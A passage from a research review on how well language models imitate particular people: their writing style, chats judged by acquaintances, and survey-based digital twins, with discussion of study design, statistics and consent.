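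*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The models wrote research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, and the researchers scored each text on three measures of word overlap with what the person had written. The most relevant samples beat random ones in all 27 combinations of model, task and measure. But shared content also raises word overlap, and a model can take suitable words from an old review of a similar product without picking up the reviewer's style. Relevant samples therefore seem to help a model match the content of a person's writing, while varied samples seem to help it match the style. Retrieval selects passages for relevance, so it may make an imitation more knowledgeable but stylistically less accurate.

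A description of someone's style is a poor substitute for samples of their writing. Patel and colleagues had each model fill in a profile covering 28 aspects of a person's writing, such as hedging, sentence length and ways of ending a text. Models that wrote from the profile alone did worse than models given samples in all 27 comparisons. The profile was more useful for revision. When models drafted from samples and then revised the draft twice with the profile, overlap scores were 10.2% higher on average than with samples alone.

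The profiles also show that following a description too closely can turn an imitation into a caricature, because people break their own habits. One profile correctly predicted a music reviewer's odd sign-off, "[2008 hyperbolium dot com]", but it also listed a fractional star rating that the reviewer left out of the next review. Another included advice against using the first person for a researcher whose next abstract contained "we propose".

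### Prompts and models

More elaborate prompts have made little difference. Zeng and Nini tested four kinds of prompt on GPT-4o. The simplest was one sentence. In the other three, GPT-4o wrote its own instructions, played an expert mimic with a list of linguistic features to watch, or drafted several versions and voted on the best. No prompt consistently did best across the six verification methods or across emails, text messages and tweets.

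Gupta and Ishihara's detailed prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 29% to 36% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 2% to 3%, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's from 3% to 0%. Sawant's methods scored within 0.024 of one another on LUAR when Qwen 3 wrote the posts. In a smaller trial with ten bloggers and GLM-4 as the writer, the gap was 0.16, so the method may matter more for some models.

The two models also kept different styles, whichever blogger they imitated. The average similarity was 0.918 between posts by Qwen, 0.839 between posts by GLM-4, and 0.753 between posts by different models. A larger model does not always imitate better. In Jemama and Kumar's test, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did better than the 32-billion-parameter version with one paragraph and with two.

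Most of these models are at least one to two years old. The newest in the sample-based tests are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, two low-cost models that Patel and colleagues used. None of these tests covers a leading model released since mid-2026. Desai and colleagues' work with Claude Opus 5.5 is more recent, but it used only usernames. The prompting results may therefore understate what current models can do.

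Refusals now complicate tests that ask a model to imitate a named person. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write poems and tweets from just a person's name and a topic. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* that ChatGPT began declining requests for a famous living author's exact style in July 2026. Repeating such a test on ChatGPT may therefore measure the refusal policy instead of the model's ability.

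### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Fine-tuning has produced the strongest results with human readers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how well models and 28 human writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Annie Ernaux, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Nearly all of the 28 came from leading American master's programmes in creative writing.

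For each author, a writer received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in a real passage by that author. The writer then wrote a passage of up to 450 words with the same content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers compared a human passage with a model's without knowing which was which. In one task they chose the better-written passage. In another they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that better matched its style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

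For the second half of the study, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's passages. They left the passages that the human writers had been asked to recreate out of the training data.

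The study reports its results as odds ratios, which here are the odds of readers choosing the model's passage divided by the odds of their choosing the human's. If readers choose the model's passage in three comparisons out of four, those odds are 3 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is 9. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that readers preferred the human's passage. An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to the model winning about 74% of comparisons, or just under three wins for every loss.

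| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | Prompted models: share won | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Expert writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The study gives the shares for fine-tuning, and the same arithmetic turns the other odds ratios into the shares for prompting.

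Experts clearly preferred the human imitations to those from prompted models, but they preferred the models' imitations after fine-tuning. General readers had no overall preference on style when the models were only prompted (51%), but they hardly agreed with one another about which passage was closer to the original, so the even split does not mean that they found each pair equally good. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the experts.

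In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons that the 28 writers and 131 lay judges gave for their choices, which help explain why the groups differed. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. A prompted model can produce clear, well-organised prose without sounding much like Ernaux, which would satisfy lay judges more easily than writers. The writers preferred human work in 82.7% of cases when the model was only prompted, but preferred the model's work in 62% after fine-tuning. The two papers share expert writers and a design, so the companion is not an independent replication.

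The contest also favoured the fine-tuned models because they had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. A win means only that a passage seemed closer to Atwood's style than a creative-writing student's attempt did, and readers never had to decide whether Atwood had written it. The main result rests on 30 passages, one from each fine-tuned model. Still, for 29 of the 30 authors, readers judging style chose the model's passage over the human one more than half the time.

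Fine-tuning a model to imitate an author and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the fine-tuning and generation costs exclude the work of turning short passages into a readable book.

In the study, authors with more published text were not easier to imitate. This finding covers only authors with roughly 1 million to 11 million word fragments each, a range estimated from the researchers' prices. It doesn't show that the same method would work on a few hundred emails.

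### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning might make imitations more appealing to readers by teaching the model the author's habits, by removing the model's own, or both. Chakrabarty and colleagues found strong evidence that it removes the model's habits. Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted passages that looked machine-written, partly because these contained more clichés, and this link largely disappeared after fine-tuning. The study did not include a model fine-tuned on a different novelist, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

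Fine-tuning can make text sound less machine-written without making it sound like the target author. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen 2.5 models to rewrite AI-edited text in the style of one scientific author. Model judges rated the results more than 20% less machine-like than the input, but an authorship classifier gave them a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the author's, which is close to chance. The study covers one person and models with at most 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often fine-tuning fails in this way.

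Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) offer evidence in *EDITORS Know Your Style!* that fine-tuning can also teach a model an author's own habits. They used books by 30 classic authors and had six classifiers attribute each imitation to one of the 30, so sounding human would not be enough to pass. A Llama 3.1 model with conventional fine-tuning scored 53 out of 100, compared with 24 for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with prompting alone.

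Copying may account for part of that lead. On a 100-point measure of word sequences shared with the author's books, the fine-tuned model scored 40 and GPT-4 scored 4. The researchers then suppressed information about content during fine-tuning to make the model rely more on style. The overlap fell to 27 while the style score rose slightly, to 57, so copying probably doesn't explain the whole lead. However, the researchers built four of the six classifiers with their own method, and no human readers took part.

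Fine-tuning also made the model worse at following instructions about content. When the researchers specified what a passage should be about, GPT-4 scored almost 100 for following the specification but only 11 for style. The conventionally fine-tuned model scored 60 and 44, and the new method 68 and 55. The gain in style may justify the loss when imitating a novelist's voice, but perhaps not in a message that has to get particular facts right.

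### Readers and software

Software can reject imitations that satisfy readers. General readers found prompted models about as good as trained writers at capturing an author's style, but most of the authorship verification methods that Zeng and Nini tried firmly rejected GPT-4o's prompted imitations. The methods rejected imitated tweets most confidently and emails least, and one network, AdHominem, was often nearly undecided. The comparison with readers is loose because a reader can pick the closer of two imitations while being quite sure that the target author wrote neither.

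Studies using verification software also reach conflicting results. Wang, Tripto and colleagues, like Zeng and Nini, used GPT-4o to imitate Enron employees, yet their networks accepted 96% of the emails. They compared each imitation with a real email that had the same content. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite one outsider's text in every target's style, so the content gave no clue to the target, and they hid most content words from three of their six methods. This is a better test of style, but it may be harder to pass than real impersonation would be. The rewritten text could keep traces of the outsider's style, and an impersonator who knows the victim would write about the victim's own affairs.

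Verification software isn't always so robust. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who tried harder often passed imitations off as the target's writing.

A detector of machine-written text might catch an imitation that authorship software accepts as the target's, because model output can be more predictable than human writing. Jemama and Kumar measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. Human essays averaged 29.5, while essays by the two Llama models averaged between 15 and 20 when the prompt contained samples. One of those models, Llama 4 Scout, had passed the authorship test almost every time.

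Fine-tuning weakens that second defence, since the novelists' imitations were detected only 3% of the time. Zeng and Nini left out fine-tuning because it takes more data and resources than a casual impersonator is likely to have, and Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test their passages with forensic verification methods. The robustness Zeng and Nini found therefore applies to prompted imitations and may not extend to fine-tuned ones, which readers liked best.

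## Testing with judges who know the person

Style software compares an imitation with samples of the target's writing. A stranger can tell whether an imitation sounds human and fits what they know about the target, which may be only a job and an age. A friend of Marta, the nurse who texts in lowercase and argues with everyone she likes, can also tell whether Marta would hold a particular opinion, remember a particular evening or let a particular insult pass.

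Models no longer have much trouble sounding human to strangers. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and a model, then say which was the human. People chose GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model playing a humanlike character, 73% of the time. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people worked in text-based teams of three and then guessed which teammates were AI. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the humans. Neither study asked the model to imitate a particular person, and a model that passes as human may still fail to pass as a specific individual.

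### Experts, employees and television viewers

Some early tests used judges who knew the target from books, office messages or television. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had judges try to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better. Readers of philosophy blogs were right 48% of the time and experts on Dennett's work 51%, though the researchers had expected 80% from the experts. The small gap between blog readers and experts suggests that their success depended mostly on a general feel for philosophy. The researchers stressed that this was not a Turing test, since judges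 could not ask questions of their own.

In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) showed employees of a company answers from their chief executive and from a model trained on the executive's earlier messages. The employees identified the model's answers correctly 59% of the time, only somewhat better than chance.

A representative sample of 948 British adults rated a model's imitations of guests on the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as more authentic than the guests' real answers. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had the model answer audience questions from the programme as the politicians, journalists and other guests who had faced them. The journal version, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), names the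 model as GPT-4 Turbo and gives the prompt, which contained the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article but no samples of how the guest talks. The imitations' advantage in authenticity was 0.55 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 when judges saw one answer at a time, and 0.28 when they saw both side by side.

Judges rated a real answer as less authentic when the researchers credited it to a randomly chosen guest. But such mismatches are easy to catch, since the wrong guest may belong to another party or profession, and the model had the guest's party and profession from the Wikipedia paragraph. The judges were also comparing tidy written answers with transcripts of people thinking aloud on live television. The study therefore shows that a model can produce what the public expects from a person in a certain role, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model can imitate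 the individual. Judges who knew the guest better gave similar ratings, but there were too few of them for a firm comparison.

A believable answer could still misrepresent the guest. The researchers examined 50 pairs of answers that judges had found different in content, and in 13 of them the model took a different position from the real person. They estimate that this happens in about 13% of all imitations.

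### One partner, human or machine

The simplest test for acquaintances is a chat with one partner, who is either the person they know or a model. In IMPersona, Shi and colleagues recruited 114 judges, each of whom knew at least one of 12 targets. Each chat started from a set topic and lasted three minutes, and the software timed the model's replies to match the target's typing speed. The judge then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human), gave a reason, and found out which it was before the next chat. The pass rate is the share of chats in which the judge took the partner for the real person.

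| Partner | Chats | Pass rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5.41% | 2.15 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 12.50% | 3.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25.00% | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25.43% | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35.14% | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 93 | 42.11% | 4.62 |
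| Llama 3.1 8B, about 13,000 examples, with memory | 108 | 44.44% | 4.78 |
| The real person | 285 | 70.53% | 2.70 |

The standard error is roughly how much a measured rate tends to differ from the true rate because the number of chats is limited. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model that the researchers fine-tuned on each target's messages. "Memory" is a form of retrieval in which a language model condenses old chats into dated notes, then groups these under broader notes. For example, notes on several quiz tournaments might be grouped under a note about competing from 2018 to 2020. During a chat, the software picks the relevant broad notes and looks up the details under them.

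The judges rejected the real person in 29% of chats, so a perfect imitation would have had a pass rate of about 71%. The best model's rate was 44%, which fell 26 points short of that. The standard error of this difference is about 5.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The judges could therefore tell the model from the real person better than by guessing, even though 44% is close to 50%.

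The set-up probably contributed to the judges' suspicion. Models were the partner in 72% of the chats, and judges could notice this because they learned each time whether the partner was a model. If most partners had been human, the pass rates of people and models might both have been higher. The human pass rate reflects such details of a study, unlike a fixed benchmark of 50%. This also applies to tests with strangers. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which is above 50% but below the 67% for actual humans.

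IMPersona has an upper baseline but no lower one, because nobody tried to pass as a friend or sibling without a model's help. We therefore can't tell whether 44% is better or worse than a human impostor would manage. A judge could also reject a model just for sounding like a machine, even if they noticed nothing out of character for the target.

A small Llama model fine-tuned on 500 examples per target did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best prompted model. Those examples contain roughly 11,000 word fragments of the target's own writing, far less than the million or more per author that Chakrabarty and colleagues used to fine-tune imitations of novelists. More data helped, and the best Llama model beat Claude by 19 points, about three times the standard error of that difference.

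Memory has a less certain benefit. It raised the pass rate by only 2 points, well within the range of chance. The average rating rose from 3.50 to 4.17 on topics that call for personal knowledge, but fell from 3.48 to 3.19 on general topics. Shi and colleagues noticed that models sometimes brought up remembered details in chats where they did not belong.

Prompted models mostly failed by being too polished and too enthusiastic. Claude once used convincing abbreviations and slang to describe missing a Christmas party, but the judge still rejected it because the target would never have been so enthusiastic. Fine-tuned models got the tone right more often but changed the subject abruptly. The researchers suspect that the models learned this from the training messages, because people in real chats often respond to events outside the conversation.

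Judges sometimes gave high scores despite false facts. One fine-tuned model without memory produced an answer saying that its first expensive purchase was a 4K camera. The judge could not remember the target ever being interested in photography, but gave a 6 out of 7 because the manner was right.

People who often texted the target were more accurate judges, while those who rarely did struggled even if they were siblings or close friends. A tester should therefore recruit people who know how the target writes. Marta's mother may be a poor choice if she and Marta only talk by phone.

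The judges who most reliably exposed a model asked about the present, for example about the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the target was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. An imitation with web search could now answer questions about the halftime show, but it would still have to make up where Marta was.

### Ranking candidate replies

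In the Individual Turing Test by Guo and colleagues, judges read replies instead of chatting. A volunteer answered 60 questions, half about everyday matters and half about lasting opinions. Five systems built on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B answered the same questions using ten years of the volunteer's messages. Judges ranked the six replies to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers given a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

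Strangers preferred replies from a system with memory but no fine-tuning over the volunteer's real replies, by a margin that would almost never arise by chance. But friends ranked the real replies first most often and preferred them even to the best system's. Because the test was otherwise the same for both groups, this is the most direct evidence that acquaintances are harder to fool, though it comes from twelve judges and one target.

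The answers to one question show what strangers may have missed. When asked to choose between big cities and smaller ones, the volunteer answered "Big cities" and gave a reason. The system that strangers liked generated an answer that favored big cities but expressed an occasional wish for the quiet of a small town. That answer sounds human, and a stranger would have no reason to find it out of character.

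Combining retrieval with fine-tuning worked best with friends, beating fine-tuning alone in 61% of direct comparisons and retrieval alone in 69%. This makes sense, because fine-tuning had helped most with everyday chat, and retrieval and memory with opinions. On automatic measures of word overlap with the volunteer's real replies, the best system improved as the researchers added older messages, up to about eight years of history, then levelled off and slipped slightly. People's habits and opinions change, and models can't easily distinguish current ones from outdated ones.

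Unlike a chat, ranking lets one judge compare several systems on the same question, but the judge can't follow up on a suspicious answer. Counting first places can also mislead, because two good imitations may split the votes and leave the real reply ahead of each. Comparing replies in pairs avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.006 for the friends' preference for the real replies over the best system's, meaning that chance alone would produce a preference at least that strong about six times in a thousand. Their test treats every comparison as independent, but the same seven friends made them all, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the *p*-value suggests.

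### A three-way chat with the real person

Wellyanto and colleagues' Personal Imitation Game adds the human impostor that IMPersona lacks. In Alan Turing's original 1950 game, a man pretended to be a woman, and a judge chatted with both and had to identify the woman. In the Personal Imitation Game, the judge chats with the target and with an impostor whom the judge and the target both know.

The researchers first ran the game without AI. They recruited ten groups of three friends, and each friend took every role once, for 30 rounds in total. The players had up to ten minutes to plan something absurd, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. The judge then said which of the other two players was the target. The judge and target each won $5 if the answer was correct, and the impostor won $10 if it was wrong.

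The judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), so friends successfully impersonated one another in the other 13. Judges who guessed wrong were still 72% confident on average, compared with 86% for those who guessed right. The judge was wrong every time in the closest group of friends, but right every time in the next two closest. Each group played only three rounds, but closeness may plausibly help people both imitate a friend and detect an imitation.

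Next, the retrieval system built from the lead author's message archive took a human player's place. Twenty of his friends took part in pairs, without knowing that an AI was involved. First, the system played the author while one friend tried to impersonate him and the other judged. The judge chose the system over the friend in 7 of 10 rounds. Later, each friend chatted with both the real author and the system, and chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

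Beating a friend's imitation shows that the system is better than a human impostor, but a system that judges cannot tell from the author should win half its rounds against him. The system won 7 of 20 rounds (35%) against the author, while friends in the all-human games had won 13 of 30 (43%) against the real target. So the system did better than friends in one comparison and slightly worse in the other. Both differences could easily be chance, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

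The rounds were not quite fair to either side. The author had to answer two chats at once, while each copy of the system handled one. But the judges had already read the system's messages in the first round, and half of them had spent that round impersonating the author. The rules also banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, because "What did I give you for your birthday?" would end the game at once. This ban made the rounds a better test of manner and personality, but it also kept judges from asking some of the questions a suspicious friend naturally would.

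| Design | What the judge does | What a perfect imitation would score | What the design leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner | Decides whether the partner is the real person or a model | The real person's own pass rate (71% in IMPersona) | A human impostor |
| Ranking | Orders the real reply and several imitations | Half of direct comparisons with the real reply | Follow-up questions |
| Three-way chat | Chooses between two partners | 50% against the real person | Off-topic personal questions |

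All three studies used models released in 2024 or earlier. The Personal Imitation Game appeared in 2026 but used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since withdrawn. Current models would probably do better, especially at avoiding the repetition and forced enthusiasm that gave the older ones away.

### How many rounds a firm answer takes

Wellyanto and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.34 for the 7 rounds out of 10. If every judge had tossed a coin, a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, would have occurred 34% of the time. For 13 out of 20, the *p*-value is 0.26. Researchers usually take a difference seriously only when the *p*-value is below 0.05, so neither result shows that the judges did anything other than guess.

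The result is too uncertain to show that the author's friends were guessing, or that the system was as convincing as he was. The 95% confidence interval for choosing the author, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 43% to 82%. His friends could therefore choose the system more often than him, or recognise him four times out of five. The interval for choosing the system over a friend is wider, from 40% to 89%.

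Even 20 rounds can rule out extreme detection rates. If friends could pick out the author 90% of the time, they would score 13 or lower in only about one study in 400. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these friends could not reliably tell the system from the author under these rules. That is perhaps the finding that matters most to someone worried about fraud.

To get a *p*-value below 0.05 from 20 rounds, the judges would have had to choose the author at least 15 times. If their true rate is 65%, that happens in only about one study in four. Researchers usually want a study to detect a real difference at least 80% of the time. The standard approximation for the number of rounds this takes is

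*n* = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5))²

where *p* is now the true rate at which judges choose the author. For *p* = 0.65, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.40 = 1.38 and the bottom is 0.15. Dividing gives 9.2, and squaring that gives about 85 rounds, more than four times as many as the study had. If the true rate were 60%, the answer would be about 194 rounds, and at 55% nearly 800. The better the imitation, the more rounds it takes to show that it is imperfect.

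A high *p*-value can mean only that the study was too small, so showing that an imitation is as good as the real person takes a different calculation. A tester has to decide in advance what counts as "as good", for example a true rate within 10 points of 50%. Showing that the rate is within that range would take about 215 rounds even if the imitation were perfect. Finding out whether the system's 35% against the real person is truly lower than the friends' 43% would take more than 500 rounds of each kind.

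These numbers assume every round is independent, so they would be too low for a study of several targets. Some people are easier to imitate than others, so ten rounds about Marta provide less information about people in general than one round about each of ten people. A common correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of rounds per target and *r* is the correlation between rounds with the same target. With ten rounds per target and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, 85 rounds become about 162, spread over 16 or 17 people. Each person would need to provide an archive and find ten friends willing to judge. IMPersona, with 12 targets and about a thousand chats, comes closest to this scale. The other two studies cover one person each, and more rounds with the same person would not show how much the results vary between people.

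### Whose consent a test needs

Most of these studies had the target's permission. The researchers who imitated Dennett asked him before building the model, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, and they advise others in their paper to seek the author's permission too. Wellyanto imitated himself. However, the ethics statement for the *Question Time* study covers the people who rated the answers and doesn't mention the 112 public figures whose names appeared on invented answers. That study's researchers relied on a provision of British copyright law to use the broadcast material.

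Judges are harder to inform fully, because telling them that an AI is present changes what they look for. Shi and colleagues told their judges, but Wellyanto and colleagues obtained separate ethics approval to deceive theirs and explained the deception afterwards. The second approach is closer to real impersonation, because victims are not warned.

The people the target chatted with pose the biggest difficulty. The lead author had written only 39% of the messages in his archive, so most of the text came from friends, relatives and former partners who had never explicitly agreed to its use. He replaced their names with codes, removed sensitive conversations and let no other researcher see the messages. During the games, a facilitator stood by to stop the chat if the system revealed something about a third person, which never happened. The team destroyed the processed archive at the end, which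 protected the correspondents but means that nobody can rerun the experiment with a newer model. Guo and colleagues describe ethics approval, anonymization and the removal of sensitive information, but mention no consent from the volunteer's correspondents.

Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard, which shows that such a test doesn't have to use messages without permission. They used a conversation only if both sides had agreed. The targets processed their own data and controlled what the models trained on it could send, so the researchers never saw the raw archives. These restrictions reduced the training data, which was already limited for some targets. Since the pass rate rose with the number of examples, an impersonator with a stolen archive might do better than the 44% measured in IMPersona.

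## Testing whether a model predicts a person's answers

Only Marta can confirm whether she holds an opinion, though a friend can say whether it sounds like her. Researchers who build digital twins therefore mostly ask the target and the model the same questions and compare their answers, rather than using judges.

### Building and scoring a digital twin

The tester collects survey answers or an interview from a person and sets some questions aside. The model gets the rest in its prompt and is asked to answer the held-back questions as that person would. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found that models imitated people more accurately when given the raw questions and answers instead of a written summary. For example, one woman chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away, but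 the summary kept only that she doesn't get annoyed.

For a question with a numerical scale, raw accuracy is usually

accuracy = 1 − |target's answer − twin's answer| / (highest option − lowest option)

If Marta answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For questions whose options have no order, testers count exact matches.

People don't always repeat their answers, so some studies ask them the same questions again about two weeks later. Retest-adjusted accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by the person's consistency. If the model matches 68% of Marta's answers, and Marta gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, the adjusted score is 85%.

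Correlation across people is calculated one question at a time. It is high if the people who gave higher answers have twins that also gave higher answers. In this invented example, four friends rate horror films from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings.

| | Marta | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Average | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | | |
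| Model A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Model B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

Model A gets the average exactly right but every individual answer wrong. (Its correlation is undefined because its answers never vary, but researchers count that as 0.) Model B also gets every individual answer wrong, and its average is too high, but it puts the four friends in the right order. Model A is more useful to a cinema chain that wants the average, and Model B is more useful to someone deciding which friend to invite. Neither model gives Marta's actual answer of 2, which an impersonator would need.

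### Interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; first released under another title) did the most to establish the method. An AI voice interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart. In the 2024 version, twins built from the interviews predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simile, a company based on the research, has since raised $100 million.

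Many survey questions have an answer that most people give, so a model can get some of them right without the interviews. Measuring how much the interviews contributed to the 85% therefore requires a baseline in which the model has no personal data, as in the tests of writing style.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) supplied that baseline on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and registered 164 outcomes in advance. The 1,784 participants had earlier answered more than 500 questions on topics including their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one person's full record and had it answer the new questions as that person. They repeated this with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and party, and then with no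 personal data.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Given a person's full record, the model scored 0.748 for accuracy, compared with 0.629 for random answers. The formula gives credit for near misses, so 0.748 does not mean that the model got three out of four answers exactly right. With no personal data, the model used its general knowledge of how people answer and scored 0.105 above random answers, which is 88% of the 0.119 improvement it made with the full record. The difference between giving the model the full record and giving it 14 demographic facts was 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

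Retest adjustment would not have revealed this. Some of the same researchers had earlier used other questions to test twins built from the same records. They found an adjusted accuracy of 88% but did not compare those twins with demographics-only twins.

Correlation improved more with the full record, rising from 0.145 to 0.197. So the 500 answers helped the model somewhat to tell people apart, though its answers were hardly any closer to theirs. A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

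Predicting people's reactions to new situations from a questionnaire may be hard, and the language model may not be the main problem. The researchers also trained a conventional statistical model on the same records, together with up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Switching to newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help either, and the best set-up of all reached 0.232.

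Peng and colleagues identified five distortions. The first was insufficient individuation, in which the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. They varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The second was stereotyping, since the full-record twins resembled the demographics-only twins more than they resembled the real people. The third was representation bias, with higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. Fourth, the twins had ideological biases, such as being more accepting of hiring algorithms than their human counterparts. Fifth, the twins were hyper-rational. They tended to know the answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they avoided some common errors of judgement.

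The last of these had an exception. People tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. The twins did not show this tendency in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a famous published one, probably because the published result was in the model's training data. A test made of well-known questions can therefore overstate how accurately a twin predicts a person's answers.

### Later results

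Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better scores from data not collected for building twins. They took 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and held back 183 questions. They gave three small open models up to 766 of each person's other answers. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' studies. Adding personal data raised one model's accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for GPT-4.1.

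Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel provides more information per question for telling individuals apart. The choice of held-back questions probably matters too. They were drawn at random from the same year's questionnaire as the answers in the prompt, and about two-thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income. Other answers can reveal such facts. For example, someone's working hours show that they have a job. Only 4% of the held-back questions were about attitudes, values or personality.

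Splitting a person's answers by date makes the test harder. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used Dutch people's answers from before 2023 to predict their answers in 2023. GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of the 2023 answers with no personal data and 53.1% with a profile and relevant past answers. The predicted distribution of answers across the whole group improved far more, with its distance from the human distribution falling from 0.530 to 0.306. Individual predictions were worst for people with rare patterns of answers, for whom a twin would most need personal data to be accurate.

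The strongest reply to Peng and colleagues comes from Park and colleagues, who revised their study in November 2026. They replaced their older model with Claude Opus 5.5, gave it survey answers as well as interviews, and tested directly for the five distortions. Twins given only demographics agreed with a generic simulation more often (75%) than with the person (61%), much as in the earlier work. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). The result for stereotyping also reversed, but narrowly.

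| Study and model | How answers were scored | No personal data | Demographics | Fullest data in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Closeness on the scale | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Qwen 3 | Closeness or exact match | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Exact match | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Agreement on survey items | – | 60.4% | 72.8% |

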